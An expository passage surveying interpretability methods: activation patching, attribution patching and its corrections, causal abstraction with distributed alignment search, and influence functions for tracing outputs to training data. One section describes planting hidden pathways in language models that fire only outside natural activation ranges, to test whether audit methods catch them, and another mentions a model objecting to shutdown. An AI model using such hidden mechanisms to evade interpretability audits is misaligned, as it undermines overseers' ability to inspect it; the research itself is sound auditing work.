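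AND gates arise whenever one component depends on another. In another of Heimersheim and Nanda's examples, a head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron combines the two words to predict "Prize". If the corrupted prompts are random words, noising identifies the head, the neuron and the representations of both words. Denoising identifies only the neuron, because its clean value already contains the result of the earlier steps.

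### How often the two directions disagree

Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that the interaction equals δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B, where δ_M is the difference in M's output between the two prompts, δ_B is the difference in the bypass, and H̄ is the average curvature of the output measure as a function of the residual stream. The interaction is therefore small if the two prompts are very similar, and zero if the later layers respond linearly.

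They ranked the attention heads of several models by each method, using exact patches, and calculated the rank correlation. In one task, the model completes a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". In another, it completes a sentence about a war or other event with an end year that must be later than the start year.

| Task | Change to the prompt | Model | Rank correlation |
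|---|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | One word, singular or plural | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| Names | Swap the names | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Later year | Starting year becomes 01 | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| Names | Replace all names | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| Names | Replace all names | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Later year | Starting year becomes 01 | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

Choosing very similar prompts could make the two directions agree, but it can also hide important components. Noising ranks one head second out of 144 when all the names change, but that head and three others of its type fall out of the top 26 when the names are only swapped. These heads help detect that a name occurs twice. A prompt with swapped names probably still contains a repeated name, so the heads' activations hardly change.

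### Heads that single patches miss

The names task is a useful test because researchers had already worked out by hand how GPT-2 small solves it. They identified a circuit of 26 heads, partly by disabling whole groups of heads at once. Some heads detect the repeated name, others direct attention away from it, and the "name movers" copy the remaining name to the output. Backup heads take over when the name movers fail.

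The table gives the effects that Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured for six of these heads, averaged over 1,000 prompt pairs in which all names change. Head 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9, and the numbers in brackets are ranks among all 144 heads.

| Head | Role | Denoising | Noising | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.575 (1) | 0.294 (12) | −2.281 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 1.085 (2) | −0.473 (142) | −1.558 |
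| 9.0 | Backup | 0.076 (12) | −0.024 (128) | −0.100 |
| 5.5 | Repetition | 0.020 (19) | 1.082 (2) | 1.062 |
| 4.11 | Repetition | 0.001 (62) | 0.451 (7) | 0.451 |
| 11.2 | Backup | −0.361 (142) | −0.359 (141) | 0.002 |

Noising underestimates the importance of heads whose work other heads can do. The four backup heads that most resemble name movers rank between 4th and 12th by denoising but between 15th and 128th by noising. For head 9.9, the strongest name mover, noising gives only 11% of the value that denoising gives, and for head 9.6 the noising value has the wrong sign. Heimersheim and Nanda had expected noising to still reveal a component that has a backup, because an earlier study found that backups made up for only about 70% of the loss.

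Denoising misses a different group, the heads that help to detect repetition. Noising ranks all nine of them in the top 26, while denoising ranks only one there. On a corrupted prompt without a repeated name, these heads can't help even when a researcher restores their clean values. Denoising measures the target exactly as defined, but a researcher who used it to judge importance would discard much of the circuit.

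Neither test detects head 11.2, which harms performance in both directions and has almost no interaction with the rest of the network as a whole. But once the researchers disabled the three name movers, its effect measured by noising changed from −0.36 to +0.24. Only patching several heads together reveals this change. Conversely, three of the four backup heads that resemble name movers had about the same effect whether or not the name movers were disabled, so a negative interaction doesn't prove that a head is a backup for them.

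The effects of individual components also don't add up to the effect of a group. Disabling the circuit's 26 heads lowered the model's preference for the right name by 4.75, but disabling all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads raise the preference by 1.44 when the circuit is working and lower it by 1.08 when the circuit is disabled. Researchers often judge a circuit by disabling everything outside it, and the result of that test also depends on interactions that no single patch can measure.

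Activation patching establishes how much one particular change alters a model's output on a given pair of prompts. The book *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as a way to make "definitive causal claims", but a patch doesn't by itself establish how much of that effect belongs to the component, and the answer may not apply to other prompts. In one circuit, the denoising effect of 22 of the 26 heads varied so much between prompts that its standard deviation exceeded its average. Patching a learned direction within an activation can also change the output through the wrong pathway, as *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) found.

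Vaidyanathan and colleagues recommend treating the interaction as information about the network instead of trying to eliminate it. Measuring it takes one patch in each direction, or about twice the usual computation. A large interaction indicates that a component's effect depends on other components, and its sign suggests how. Researchers still have to patch components in pairs or groups to find out which ones are involved.

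### Test networks without interactions

Researchers sometimes check patching methods on networks whose workings they know. The Tracr compiler turns a short program into transformer weights, so the program gives the ground truth about which components matter. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the interaction in all 129 Tracr programs in the InterpBench benchmark. In 99 of them, it was below 0.00001 for every component and every input pair. In the other 30, it was zero in nearly half of the cases where a patch changed the output.

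Tracr stores each program variable in its own part of the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. An interaction can arise only if an operation combines a patched variable with something else that differs between the prompts, for example by comparing two counts. Noising and denoising therefore almost always agree in Tracr networks, and a benchmark built from them makes activation patching look more reliable than it is in trained models.

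### Estimating patches from gradients

Exact patching takes a separate run of the network for each component. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, calculate that Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, has 2.7 billion neuron activations on a 1,024-token prompt. Attribution patching estimates the effects of all of them at once, using two ordinary runs and one backward pass, which computes gradients.

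Let m be a component's activation on the clean prompt, m + δ its activation on the corrupted prompt, and f(m) the output measure when everything else stays clean. The Taylor expansion of the change in output is

f(m + δ) − f(m) = ∇f·δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder,

where ∇f is the gradient of f at m and H is the matrix of its second derivatives. The left side is the noising effect with its sign reversed. Attribution patching keeps only the first term on the right, ∇f·δ, so its error is the sum of the other two. The remainder is at most L‖δ‖³/6, where L limits how quickly H changes between the two activations.

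The gap between the estimate and the exact patch is separate from the gap between the exact patch and the component's causal effect. Suppose the output depends on a component m and a bypass b, both equal to 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one.

| Output | Gradient estimate of noising | Exact noising | Exact denoising |
|---|---|---|---|
| m × b | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| m² + b | 2 | 1 | 1 |

For m × b, which acts as an AND gate, the estimate is exact, but the patching effect it estimates includes an interaction. For m² + b, there is no interaction, but the estimate is twice the true value. The estimate's error comes from curvature along the component's own change, while the interaction comes from curvature between that change and the change in the bypass. Making the estimate more accurate therefore does not remove the interaction.

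Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, compared estimated and exact effects for the connections in a small model that completes Python documentation. The match was weak (R² = 0.27), and the estimates tended to be about twice as large as the exact effects. In the outliers they examined, the output changed quickly at the start of the path from the clean to the corrupted activation and then levelled off, so the initial slope overstated the total change.

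Even so, attribution patching did better overall than ACDC, an automated method that uses exact patches, at recovering circuits that people had found by hand. This is possible because matching a known circuit is a different target from matching the result of an exact patch. Syed and colleagues acknowledge that known circuits are an imperfect target, since circuits found by hand contain mistakes.

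Attribution patching fails completely with the metric that ACDC's developers recommended, which is the KL divergence of the model's output from the output of the unpatched model. This divergence is at its minimum on the clean run, where its gradient is zero, so attribution patching gives every component an effect of zero.

### Components that the estimate overlooks

Researchers usually use attribution patching to shortlist components, then check them with exact patches. This check catches components whose effects the estimate exaggerated, but misses those wrongly left off the shortlist. Kramár and colleagues therefore focused on these false negatives and found two common causes.

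The first is saturated attention. An attention head divides its attention between words by converting scores into weights that add up to 1. With two words, the weight on the first is 1/(1 + e^−s), where s is the difference between their scores. At s = 6, the weight is 0.998 and small changes in s barely affect it. A patch that lowers s to 0 reduces the weight by 0.498, but the gradient at s = 6 predicts a reduction of only 0.015.

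The second cause is cancellation between direct and indirect effects. Suppose a component raises the output by 1.00 directly and lowers it by 0.90 through later layers, for a true effect of 0.10. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimate is 1.00 − 0.99 = 0.01, a tenth of the true effect.

Their improved method, AtP*, addresses both kinds of error. It recalculates the attention weights exactly and uses gradients only for the rest of the network, which corrects the first kind of error with little extra computation. To make cancellation less likely, it repeats the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates. In tests on models with up to 12 billion parameters, attribution patching found the most important components with less computation than any of the alternatives tested,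 and AtP* performed even better.

AtP* can still miss components, so Kramár and colleagues add a statistical check. They patch random subsets of components and compare subsets that include a given component with those that don't. This gives an upper bound, at a chosen confidence level, on the largest effect that the shortlist missed. The check relies on the effects of components roughly adding up. It also bounds only the effects that noising would show, so a component with a good backup could pass unnoticed. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that later components can compensate for a patch, which could produce false negatives that their evaluation doesn't count.

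### Flagging and correcting bad estimates

In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) traced most of the error in attribution patching to the way the rest of the network responds to a patch, rather than to the curvature of the patched neuron's own activation function. The curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times as large as that of the activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting the estimates with the activation function's curvature alone gave errors above 750%, worse than no correction.

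One proposed reliability score, |½ δᵀHδ| / |∇f·δ|, compares the first term that attribution patching leaves out with the one it keeps. Computing it takes one more backward pass and no exact patches. The proposed rule is to treat an estimate as suspect if its score is above 0.3. On Pythia-410M, a small language model, this rule flagged 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half, but only 36% of the estimates it flagged were that bad. The score identified bad estimates much better when the quarter of components with the smallest effects, which matter least, were excluded.

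The correction adds the missing term, ½ δᵀHδ, to the estimate. For large changes, it can be split into several steps between the two activations, with new derivatives at each step. The attention example shows why the steps matter:

| Patch | True change in weight | Gradient estimate | Corrected, one step | Corrected, five steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s from 6 to 0 | −0.498 | −0.015 | −0.059 | −0.488 |
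| s from 0 to 6 | 0.498 | 1.500 | 1.500 | 0.508 |

The reliability score for the first patch is about 3, which is a clear warning. For the second patch, the estimate is three times too large, but the score is zero because the second derivative happens to be zero at s = 0. A score calculated at one end of the path doesn't measure curvature further along.

Zhang and Wang tested the correction on models with up to 9 billion parameters. The table shows the average error for the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

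| Model and task | No correction | One step | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.78 | 8.42 | 3.54 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, later year | 19.51 | 7.75 | 6.51 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.19 | 50.50 | 48.69 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.34 | 47.48 | 18.03 |

The first row shows an 82% reduction, the largest for any model with at least 8 billion parameters. On factual questions, the same correction removed only 8% of the error, and on Pythia-410M a single step more than doubled the error. Correcting only the flagged components can take much less computation. In GPT-2 small, with a stricter threshold of 0.1, this gave 97% of the benefit with 28% of the computation.

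An older remedy, integrated gradients, averages the gradient over several points between the two activations. Applied to one head at a time, it was about as accurate as the five-step correction for the same number of backward passes per head. However, Zhang and Wang estimate that it would take about 25 days per task on one graphics processor for an 8-billion-parameter model. A faster version moves all components at once. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) uses it to study how changes to a model's activations affect its refusals. Because the components move together, the scores include interactions between them and no longer estimate the effect of patching one component alone. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, instead use a small number of exact patches to correct the remaining estimates.

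Both gaps affect head 4.11 of GPT-2 small, which helps detect repeated names. In Zhang and Wang's experiment, exact patching ranked the head 7th, but attribution patching underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked it 27th. The reliability score flagged the estimate, and a one-step correction raised the head to 12th. A perfect correction would have returned it to 7th. In Vaidyanathan and colleagues' experiment, which used different prompts, the head also ranked 7th by noising, but it ranked 62nd by denoising, with an effect of almost zero.

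## Showing that a network implements a proposed algorithm

Activation patching measures how much one component affects an answer. Some researchers want to establish the stronger claim that a network computes its answer by the same steps as a simple algorithm, which they could then use to predict how the network will behave. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) sets out a theory of when such a claim is true.

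The target in this theory is that the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. Researchers match each of the algorithm's variables with a separate part of the network's activations. The algorithm is a causal abstraction if setting any of these parts to a new value always has the same effect as setting the matching variable in the algorithm. The matching matters because, as *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out, agreement between a network and an algorithm under interventions does not necessarily show where the network represents each variable.

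Researchers can't test every value the activations could take, so they measure a proxy called interchange intervention accuracy. They run the network on one input (the base), replace part of its activations with those from another input (the source), and make the corresponding swap in the algorithm. The accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same answer. This proxy covers only activation values that real inputs produce, and it checks the final answer but not the intermediate steps.

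### Learning where to swap

A network may spread each variable over many neurons. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give the example of a network that computes p AND q for two bits. Its two neurons store the bits rotated by 20 degrees:

h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q, h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q.

The network answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8, which happens only when both bits are 1.

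Suppose a researcher matches p with h₁ and q with h₂. The base input is p = 0, q = 1 and the source input is p = 1, q = 1. Replacing the base's p with the source's p in the algorithm gives 1 AND 1, which is true. Replacing the base's h₁ with the source's h₁ in the network gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the network answers "false". If the researcher first rotates the activations back by 20 degrees, the two coordinates are exactly p and q, and every swap gives the predicted answer.

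The wrong match still has an interchange accuracy of 94%, because this pair is the only one of the 16 possible pairs of base and source that gives the wrong answer when h₁ is swapped. A network that always answered "false" would score 75%, because AND is usually false. An interchange accuracy is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what a trivial match would score.

Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and Wu's team introduced, leaves the network's weights unchanged and uses gradient descent to learn a rotation that makes swaps produce the algorithm's answers as often as possible. DAS therefore optimises the same score that researchers use as evidence that the network implements the algorithm.

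Geiger and colleagues tested DAS on a small network that takes two pairs of objects and decides whether the pairs are both equal or both unequal, as opposed to one of each. The natural algorithm checks each pair for equality, then compares the two results. DAS matched this algorithm to the network's first layer with 100% accuracy, while a search over groups of whole neurons reached only 60%. Guessing would give about 50%.

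Even a 100% match can be misleading about what a variable represents. The researchers also studied a version of the language model BERT that judges whether one sentence follows from another, where the sentences differ in a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". DAS found a perfect match for a variable that records whether the first word implies the second. But the researchers could split the matched activations into two parts that stored the identities of the two words, with an accuracy of up to 98%, so the network had stored the words rather than the relation between them. In the equality network, the same kind of split scored only about 50%, which is better evidence that this network represents equality.

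### Maps of unlimited complexity

DAS uses a rotation, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the map between network and algorithm to be linear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without some such restriction, any network that solves a task matches any algorithm that solves it. Their theorem assumes that

- the possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are,
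- different inputs always produce different activations in every layer,
- for every layer and every answer, some activations lead to that answer, and
- the network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.

The names task from the patching experiments, in which a model must give whichever of two names occurs only once, shows why the theorem holds. Suppose the proposed algorithm first computes which name is repeated. Each prompt produces different activations, so a sufficiently complex map can identify the prompt from them and assign the algorithm's variable the correct value. After a swap, the map must convert the altered variables back into activations. It has enough information to compute the algorithm's answer, and some activations make the network output that answer, so the map can select those. In that case the map computes the algorithm's answer and the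 network only outputs it.

Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps, using reversible neural networks as the maps and Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. On the names task, the maps reached 100% accuracy even for untrained models with random weights. The largest model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map matched it to the algorithm almost perfectly throughout training.

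Complex maps also removed differences between layers that appeared with linear maps. In the equality network, linear maps worked much better in the first layer than in the third, which suggests where the network computes its variables. With a complex map, accuracy was close to 100% in every layer.

The theorem shows that a perfect map exists, but not that it will work on inputs outside its training data. When Sutter and colleagues tested their maps on names absent from training, accuracy was low. Maps that failed this test had passed another that used new prompts with familiar names, so testing on new names was needed to expose them.

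### What a linear map buys and assumes

A rotation cannot identify individual prompts or compute a complicated function, so it leaves more of the computation to the network. In the experiment with the largest Pythia model, the linear map's accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's skill at the task, as a useful proxy should, and came close to 100% only at the end of training.

The restriction is not a complete safeguard. The linear map sometimes scored higher on the task than the model did, so Sutter and colleagues suspect that it too may learn part of the task. Geiger and colleagues found that DAS could not beat chance on small random networks. But when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input, there was enough random structure for DAS to raise the accuracy.

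Linear maps also assume that the network stores each variable along linear directions. If it doesn't, accuracy may be low because the map is too limited, even if the network implements the algorithm. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known example of a pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable non-linearly, but it cites small recurrent networks that do. Researchers have to choose which maps to allow, just as with V-information they have to decide in advance what the reader of the activations can compute. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to make that choice, but recommend linear maps where there is independent reason to think the relevant features are linear.

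### Right answers through an unused pathway

Even when the map is linear and the swap produces the correct answer, the swap may work through a pathway that the network never uses on ordinary inputs. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives a simple example, a network that copies a number x by computing three activations, (h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x), and then outputting 2h₂ + h₃. The signal passes through h₃. The activation h₁ is disconnected, meaning that it has no effect on the output. The activation h₂ is dormant, meaning that it could change the output but is always zero.

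With a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, swapping h₃ changes the activations from (1, 0, 1) to (1, 0, 5), so the output is 5, as expected. Swapping along the diagonal direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 also gives 5. The two inputs differ in this direction only because of h₁, but the swap moves h₁ and h₂ equally and produces (3, 2, 1), so the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Both swaps give perfect interchange accuracy, although the diagonal swap leaves h₃ untouched and changes the output by activating h₂.

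Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small on the names task. They used DAS to find two directions that encode which name comes first, one in an MLP that earlier work had found unimportant for the task and one in the residual stream. They then removed the disconnected part of each direction and repeated the swap. In the table, a shift of 100% means that the model no longer prefers the right name on average.

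| What they swapped | Shift in preference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Residual stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

Most of the MLP direction's effect depended on its disconnected part, which cannot influence the output by itself. The residual stream direction's effect hardly depended on its disconnected part, which in this case is the part that the three main name-copying heads do not read.

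Makelov and colleagues expect such misleading directions in most MLPs between two components that communicate through the residual stream. At least three quarters of the dimensions inside a GPT-2 MLP are disconnected, and the information in the residual stream usually leaves a trace in them. DAS can combine this trace with a dormant direction. When the researchers replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers, DAS found an even more effective direction, so the existence of such a direction is little evidence of what the MLP learned.

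In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) dispute the label "illusion" because they think the directions reflect how networks distribute information. They also show that the test can reject a genuine direction. In the copying network, removing the disconnected part of the h₃ direction leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Swapping along this remainder raises the output from 1 to only 1.8, so h₃ itself would count as an illusion.

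The misleading diagonal does better by the same calculation, with an output of 2.6. Rescaling each remainder to length one makes both swaps give the full 5. The test can't separate the two directions in either case, because only one direction affects this network's single output. An MLP in GPT-2 small has 768 outputs, so the test can be more informative there.

Wu and colleagues also consider 4.2% accuracy a failure to find anything, since GPT-2 solves over 90% of these prompts. A large percentage shift can mean little, since lowering the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 counts as a shift of about 50%. But in this experiment GPT-2 preferred the right name by about 33 to 1 on average. Makelov and colleagues note that three components with such an effect could together change the answer.

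The objection to their other experiment, on factual recall, is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues argue that this training only produces a direction that makes the model return one particular answer. The dispute did not settle how often DAS finds misleading directions, partly because nobody knew which successful swaps in a real model were genuine.

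### Planting pathways to get ground truth

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, created that ground truth by adding hidden pathways to four pretrained models, GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each pathway responds only when activity in a later layer exceeds the highest level that any test prompt produces, so it never affects the model's ordinary answers. To find out whether a successful swap depended on the pathways, they switched the pathways off and checked whether the answer changed back. They ran 1,405,500 interventions. They tested the planted pathways on two tasks, choosing "he" or "she" after a phrase such as "The king from Paris said that" and choosing a singular or plural verb. They also ran the names task on three of the unmodified models.

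A swap that uses a hidden pathway might produce unusual activations, so Liu and Chen tested the distance from the swapped activation to the nearest natural one as a warning sign. They measured how well this distance distinguished successes through a planted pathway from genuine ones, using AUROC (0.5 is guessing).

They also developed a test of the swap's downstream effects, which limits every later MLP neuron to the range of values it has in natural runs with the same answer and measures how much of the model's preference disappears. A variant first moves the later activations towards natural combinations of values. The ranges of results in the table cover all four models.

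| Task and pathway | Distance | Downstream test | With natural combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, outside natural ranges | 0.21–0.44 | 0.82–0.94 | 0.82–0.93 |
| Verb, outside natural ranges | 0.22–0.62 | 0.88–1.00 | 0.87–0.99 |
| Gender, within natural ranges | 0.25–0.46 | 0.39–0.70 | 0.48–0.85 |
| Verb, within natural ranges | 0.20–0.54 | 0.63–0.94 | 0.75–0.90 |

On the gender task, distance from natural activations was worse than guessing for every model, because successes through planted pathways were closer to those activations than genuine successes were. A plausible reason is that the planted pathways let a small change alter the answer, while the model's own mechanism often needs a larger one.

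The downstream test scores high partly because it looks for neurons outside their natural ranges, and most of the planted pathways push neurons outside those ranges. The harder pathways spread their effect over 128 neurons and keep each one within its range, so only the combination is unnatural. The basic test often missed these pathways, and no method was reliable on the gender task in Qwen.

When Liu and Chen trained DAS on the modified models, it often found the planted pathways. The next table shows the percentage of DAS's successes in which pathways outside natural ranges supplied more than half of the preference for the answer.

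| Model | Gender | Verb |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 90–95 | 0.2–7 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 81–91 | 17–26 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 86–97 | 46–47 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95–100 | 47–76 |

These figures show that DAS will use a shortcut if one is available and easier than the model's own mechanism. It mostly did not use the shortcut on the verb task in GPT-2, where the natural signal for the verb is strong. It also used pathways within natural ranges less often, and they accounted for 6% to 25% of successes on the gender task.

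Liu and Chen tried a penalty on unnatural downstream activity only in GPT-2, where it helped. On the gender task, it cut the planted pathways' share of DAS successes from at least 98.5% to under 5%, while DAS's success rate fell from 94–98% to 87–89%. The penalty helped little when they barred DAS from the directions that carry the genuine signal. DAS then succeeded less often, but 92–100% of its remaining successes still relied on the planted pathways.

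The benchmark doesn't show how common such pathways are in ordinary models. To study this, Liu and Chen applied the downstream test to unmodified models and counted the successes that lost more than a typical natural preference does. In GPT-2 and the Pythia models, at most 0.8% of the successes of standard methods, including DAS, crossed that threshold. In Pythia-6.9B, they also barred DAS from the main direction of variation and from the direction it had found before. DAS still succeeded 2,232 times, and none of these successes failed the test. The genuine signal probably extends over more directions than they excluded.

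In unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, standard methods produced no suspicious cases on average, but the same restricted form of DAS did. The test flagged 49 of its 154 successes on the verb task and 10 of 71 on the gender task. Liu and Chen call these cases candidates because they cannot confirm the mechanism without a planted pathway. Limiting some neurons can also make later layers compensate in ways that distort the result. The low rates elsewhere are only partly reassuring, because in the modified models the same criterion caught 80% to 94% of successes that used pathways outside natural ranges, but at most 2.6% of those that used pathways within them.

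## Tracing behaviour back to training examples

If a language model repeats a false claim or objects to being shut down, its developers may want to know which training documents led it to do so. Training data attribution scores each training example by its contribution to a particular output. The usual target is the leave-one-out effect, which is how the output would differ if the developers had trained the model without that example. Measuring this directly takes a new training run for every example, so researchers estimate it from the one model they have.

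### The influence function

*Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought a tool from robust statistics to deep learning. The method calculates how the model responds to a tiny change in a training example's weight, rather than to the example's removal.

Let L(z, θ) be the loss on example z of a model with parameters θ, and let R(θ) be the average loss over all n training examples. Training finds the θ* that minimises R. If z receives a small extra weight ε, the new minimum satisfies

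∇R(θ) + ε∇L(z, θ) = 0.

Differentiating with respect to ε at ε = 0 gives H·dθ/dε + ∇L(z, θ*) = 0, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of R. The parameters therefore move at the rate −H⁻¹∇L(z, θ*). Removing z lowers its weight by 1/n, so the loss on a test case z′ changes by approximately

(1/n) ∇L(z′, θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*).

A positive value means that z helped the model with z′. Like attribution patching, this is a first-order estimate. It assumes that training reached a minimum, that the loss curves upwards in every direction (otherwise H may have no inverse), and that the model's response stays nearly linear as the example's weight falls to zero.

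The simplest case is the mean of ten numbers, m, which minimises the average of the loss L = ½(z − θ)². At the minimum, the gradient for a number z is m − z, and H is 1. The influence function predicts that removing z shifts the mean by (m − z)/10, while the exact shift is (m − z)/9. If the mean is 5 and z is 14, the predicted shift is −0.9 and the exact shift is −1, an error of 10%. The two differ because removing z also removes a tenth of the total curvature, but the formula holds the curvature fixed. With 10,000 numbers, the error would be 0.01%.

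Errors are larger for groups of examples. If five of the ten numbers are removed, their estimates add up to only half the true shift. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (2025) corrects each estimate for the curvature that its own example contributes, then adds the results. Here the correction makes the estimate for a single removal exact, but raises the total for five only from 50% to 56% of the true shift. The method is meant for high-dimensional models, where one example can supply much of the curvature in some direction.

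### What the estimate measures in a network

The estimate does much worse on deep networks, even though they have far more than ten training examples, because they break its assumptions. Developers usually stop training before it reaches a minimum, many different minima fit the data equally well, and the curvature in some directions is zero or negative. Researchers add a constant λ, called damping, to the curvature in every direction so that they can invert the curvature matrix.

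In an early test on an unconverged network with 2,616 parameters, Koh and Liang found a correlation of 0.86 between estimated and actual changes for the 100 examples with the highest estimated influence. However, they measured the actual changes by removing an example and continuing to train from the existing weights, not by training a new network.

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, compared the estimates with both kinds of retraining and with a third quantity, the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). They trained five networks on handwritten digits and deleted 20 random examples from each network's training data, one at a time. The table shows the correlation between estimated and measured changes in test loss.

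| Network | New training run | Continued training | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

With 20 deletions, a correlation between about −0.44 and 0.44 is hard to distinguish from chance, so the retraining columns show no consistent relationship.

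The PBRF is the set of parameters θ that minimises

(1/n) Σᵢ Dᵢ(f(θ, xᵢ), f(θˢ, xᵢ)) − (1/n) L(z, θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖²,

where θˢ are the trained parameters and f(θ, xᵢ) is the network's output for training input i. Dᵢ is a Bregman divergence, which measures how far the output has moved from the trained network's output. For cross-entropy it is the KL divergence between the two predictions, much like the penalty that keeps a language model close to its reference. In words, the PBRF describes how the trained network would change if it had to do worse on z while keeping its predictions and weights as close as possible to what they were.

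Bae and colleagues attribute most of the mismatch between influence-function estimates and retraining to three causes. Retraining can end at a different minimum, damping holds the weights near their old values, and continued training adds the effect of training for longer. In most networks, the errors from assuming a linear response and from approximately inverting the matrix were at least ten times smaller, though the linearity error rose sharply when they removed more examples.

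The effect of stopping early also appears in the mean example. Suppose ten numbers average 5, training starts at 0 and stops at 4, and the number to remove is a 5.

| Measurement | Change in the model's estimate |
|---|---|
| Repeat the same training without the 5 | 0 |
| Continue training to the minimum without the 5 | +1 |
| PBRF without damping | −0.11 |
| Influence function | −0.10 |

Suppose a model is trained to estimate the mean of a set of numbers, but training stops before the estimate reaches the mean. Removing a number equal to the mean and retraining should change nothing, because the remaining numbers have the same mean. If training instead continues from the current estimate without that number, the estimate moves, but only because training is being completed. The proximal Bregman response function (PBRF) avoids this effect by penalising changes from the model's current predictions.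 However, it moves the estimate away from the removed number, so it also differs from the original target, which is the effect of retraining without the example.

Bae and colleagues reject earlier claims that influence functions are fragile, and conclude that they accurately estimate a different quantity, the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF), instead of the leave-one-out effect. This helps people who develop the algorithms, because the PBRF is a much easier ground truth to compute and they can check their calculations against it. It helps people who use the scores less, because the PBRF's definition includes the formula's own simplifications. A close match therefore shows that the calculation is accurate, but not that the score is relevant to the user's question. Users need the leave-one-out effect to decide whether a document caused a harmful behaviour, but not to find mislabelled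 examples, which they can do by inspecting the highest-scoring ones.

A proxy can also be useful for something other than its target. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) used influence scores to select the 2.5% of four language models' fine-tuning data estimated to make the models more or less likely to decline unanswerable questions. Deleting these examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Rewriting their responses to decline, or to answer, changed the behaviour in the intended direction and by more than rewriting random examples did. The scores poorly predicted the effects of deleting and reweighting examples, which they are designed to predict, but they did identify examples worth rewriting. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues that attribution should be judged by how useful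 it is for decisions about pretraining data.

### Approximations for language models

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) applies the method to models with up to 52 billion parameters. A curvature matrix with 52 billion rows is too large to store, so the paper uses further approximations.

Damping makes the matrix invertible, but it also changes the answer. The formula divides each component of the gradient by the curvature in that direction. Where the curvature is 0.001, this multiplies the component by 1,000, but adding λ = 0.1 to the curvature reduces the multiplier to about 10. Damping therefore suppresses the directions in which the parameters can move furthest with little change in the loss.

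Kronecker-factored curvature (K-FAC) treats the layers of the network as independent. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its curvature matrix still has a trillion entries. The gradient of these weights is a product of the layer's input and the gradient at its output. K-FAC assumes these two are statistically independent, which reduces the trillion entries to two matrices of a million entries each. Grosse and colleagues used a variant, EK-FAC, that corrects some of the resulting error.

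They checked their estimates against the PBRF, using small networks and a language model with 810 million parameters. EK-FAC matched the PBRF about as well as a much slower standard method. They did not compare the estimates with retraining, and they leave open how well the PBRF captures the aspects of training they want to understand. They expect the method to miss large reorganisations of a network during training.

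Other methods save memory by using a random projection to compress each gradient into a much shorter list of numbers, which roughly preserves the products between gradients. Some also scale every gradient to length one so that a few large ones don't dominate. The score then measures similarity and no longer estimates a change in loss.

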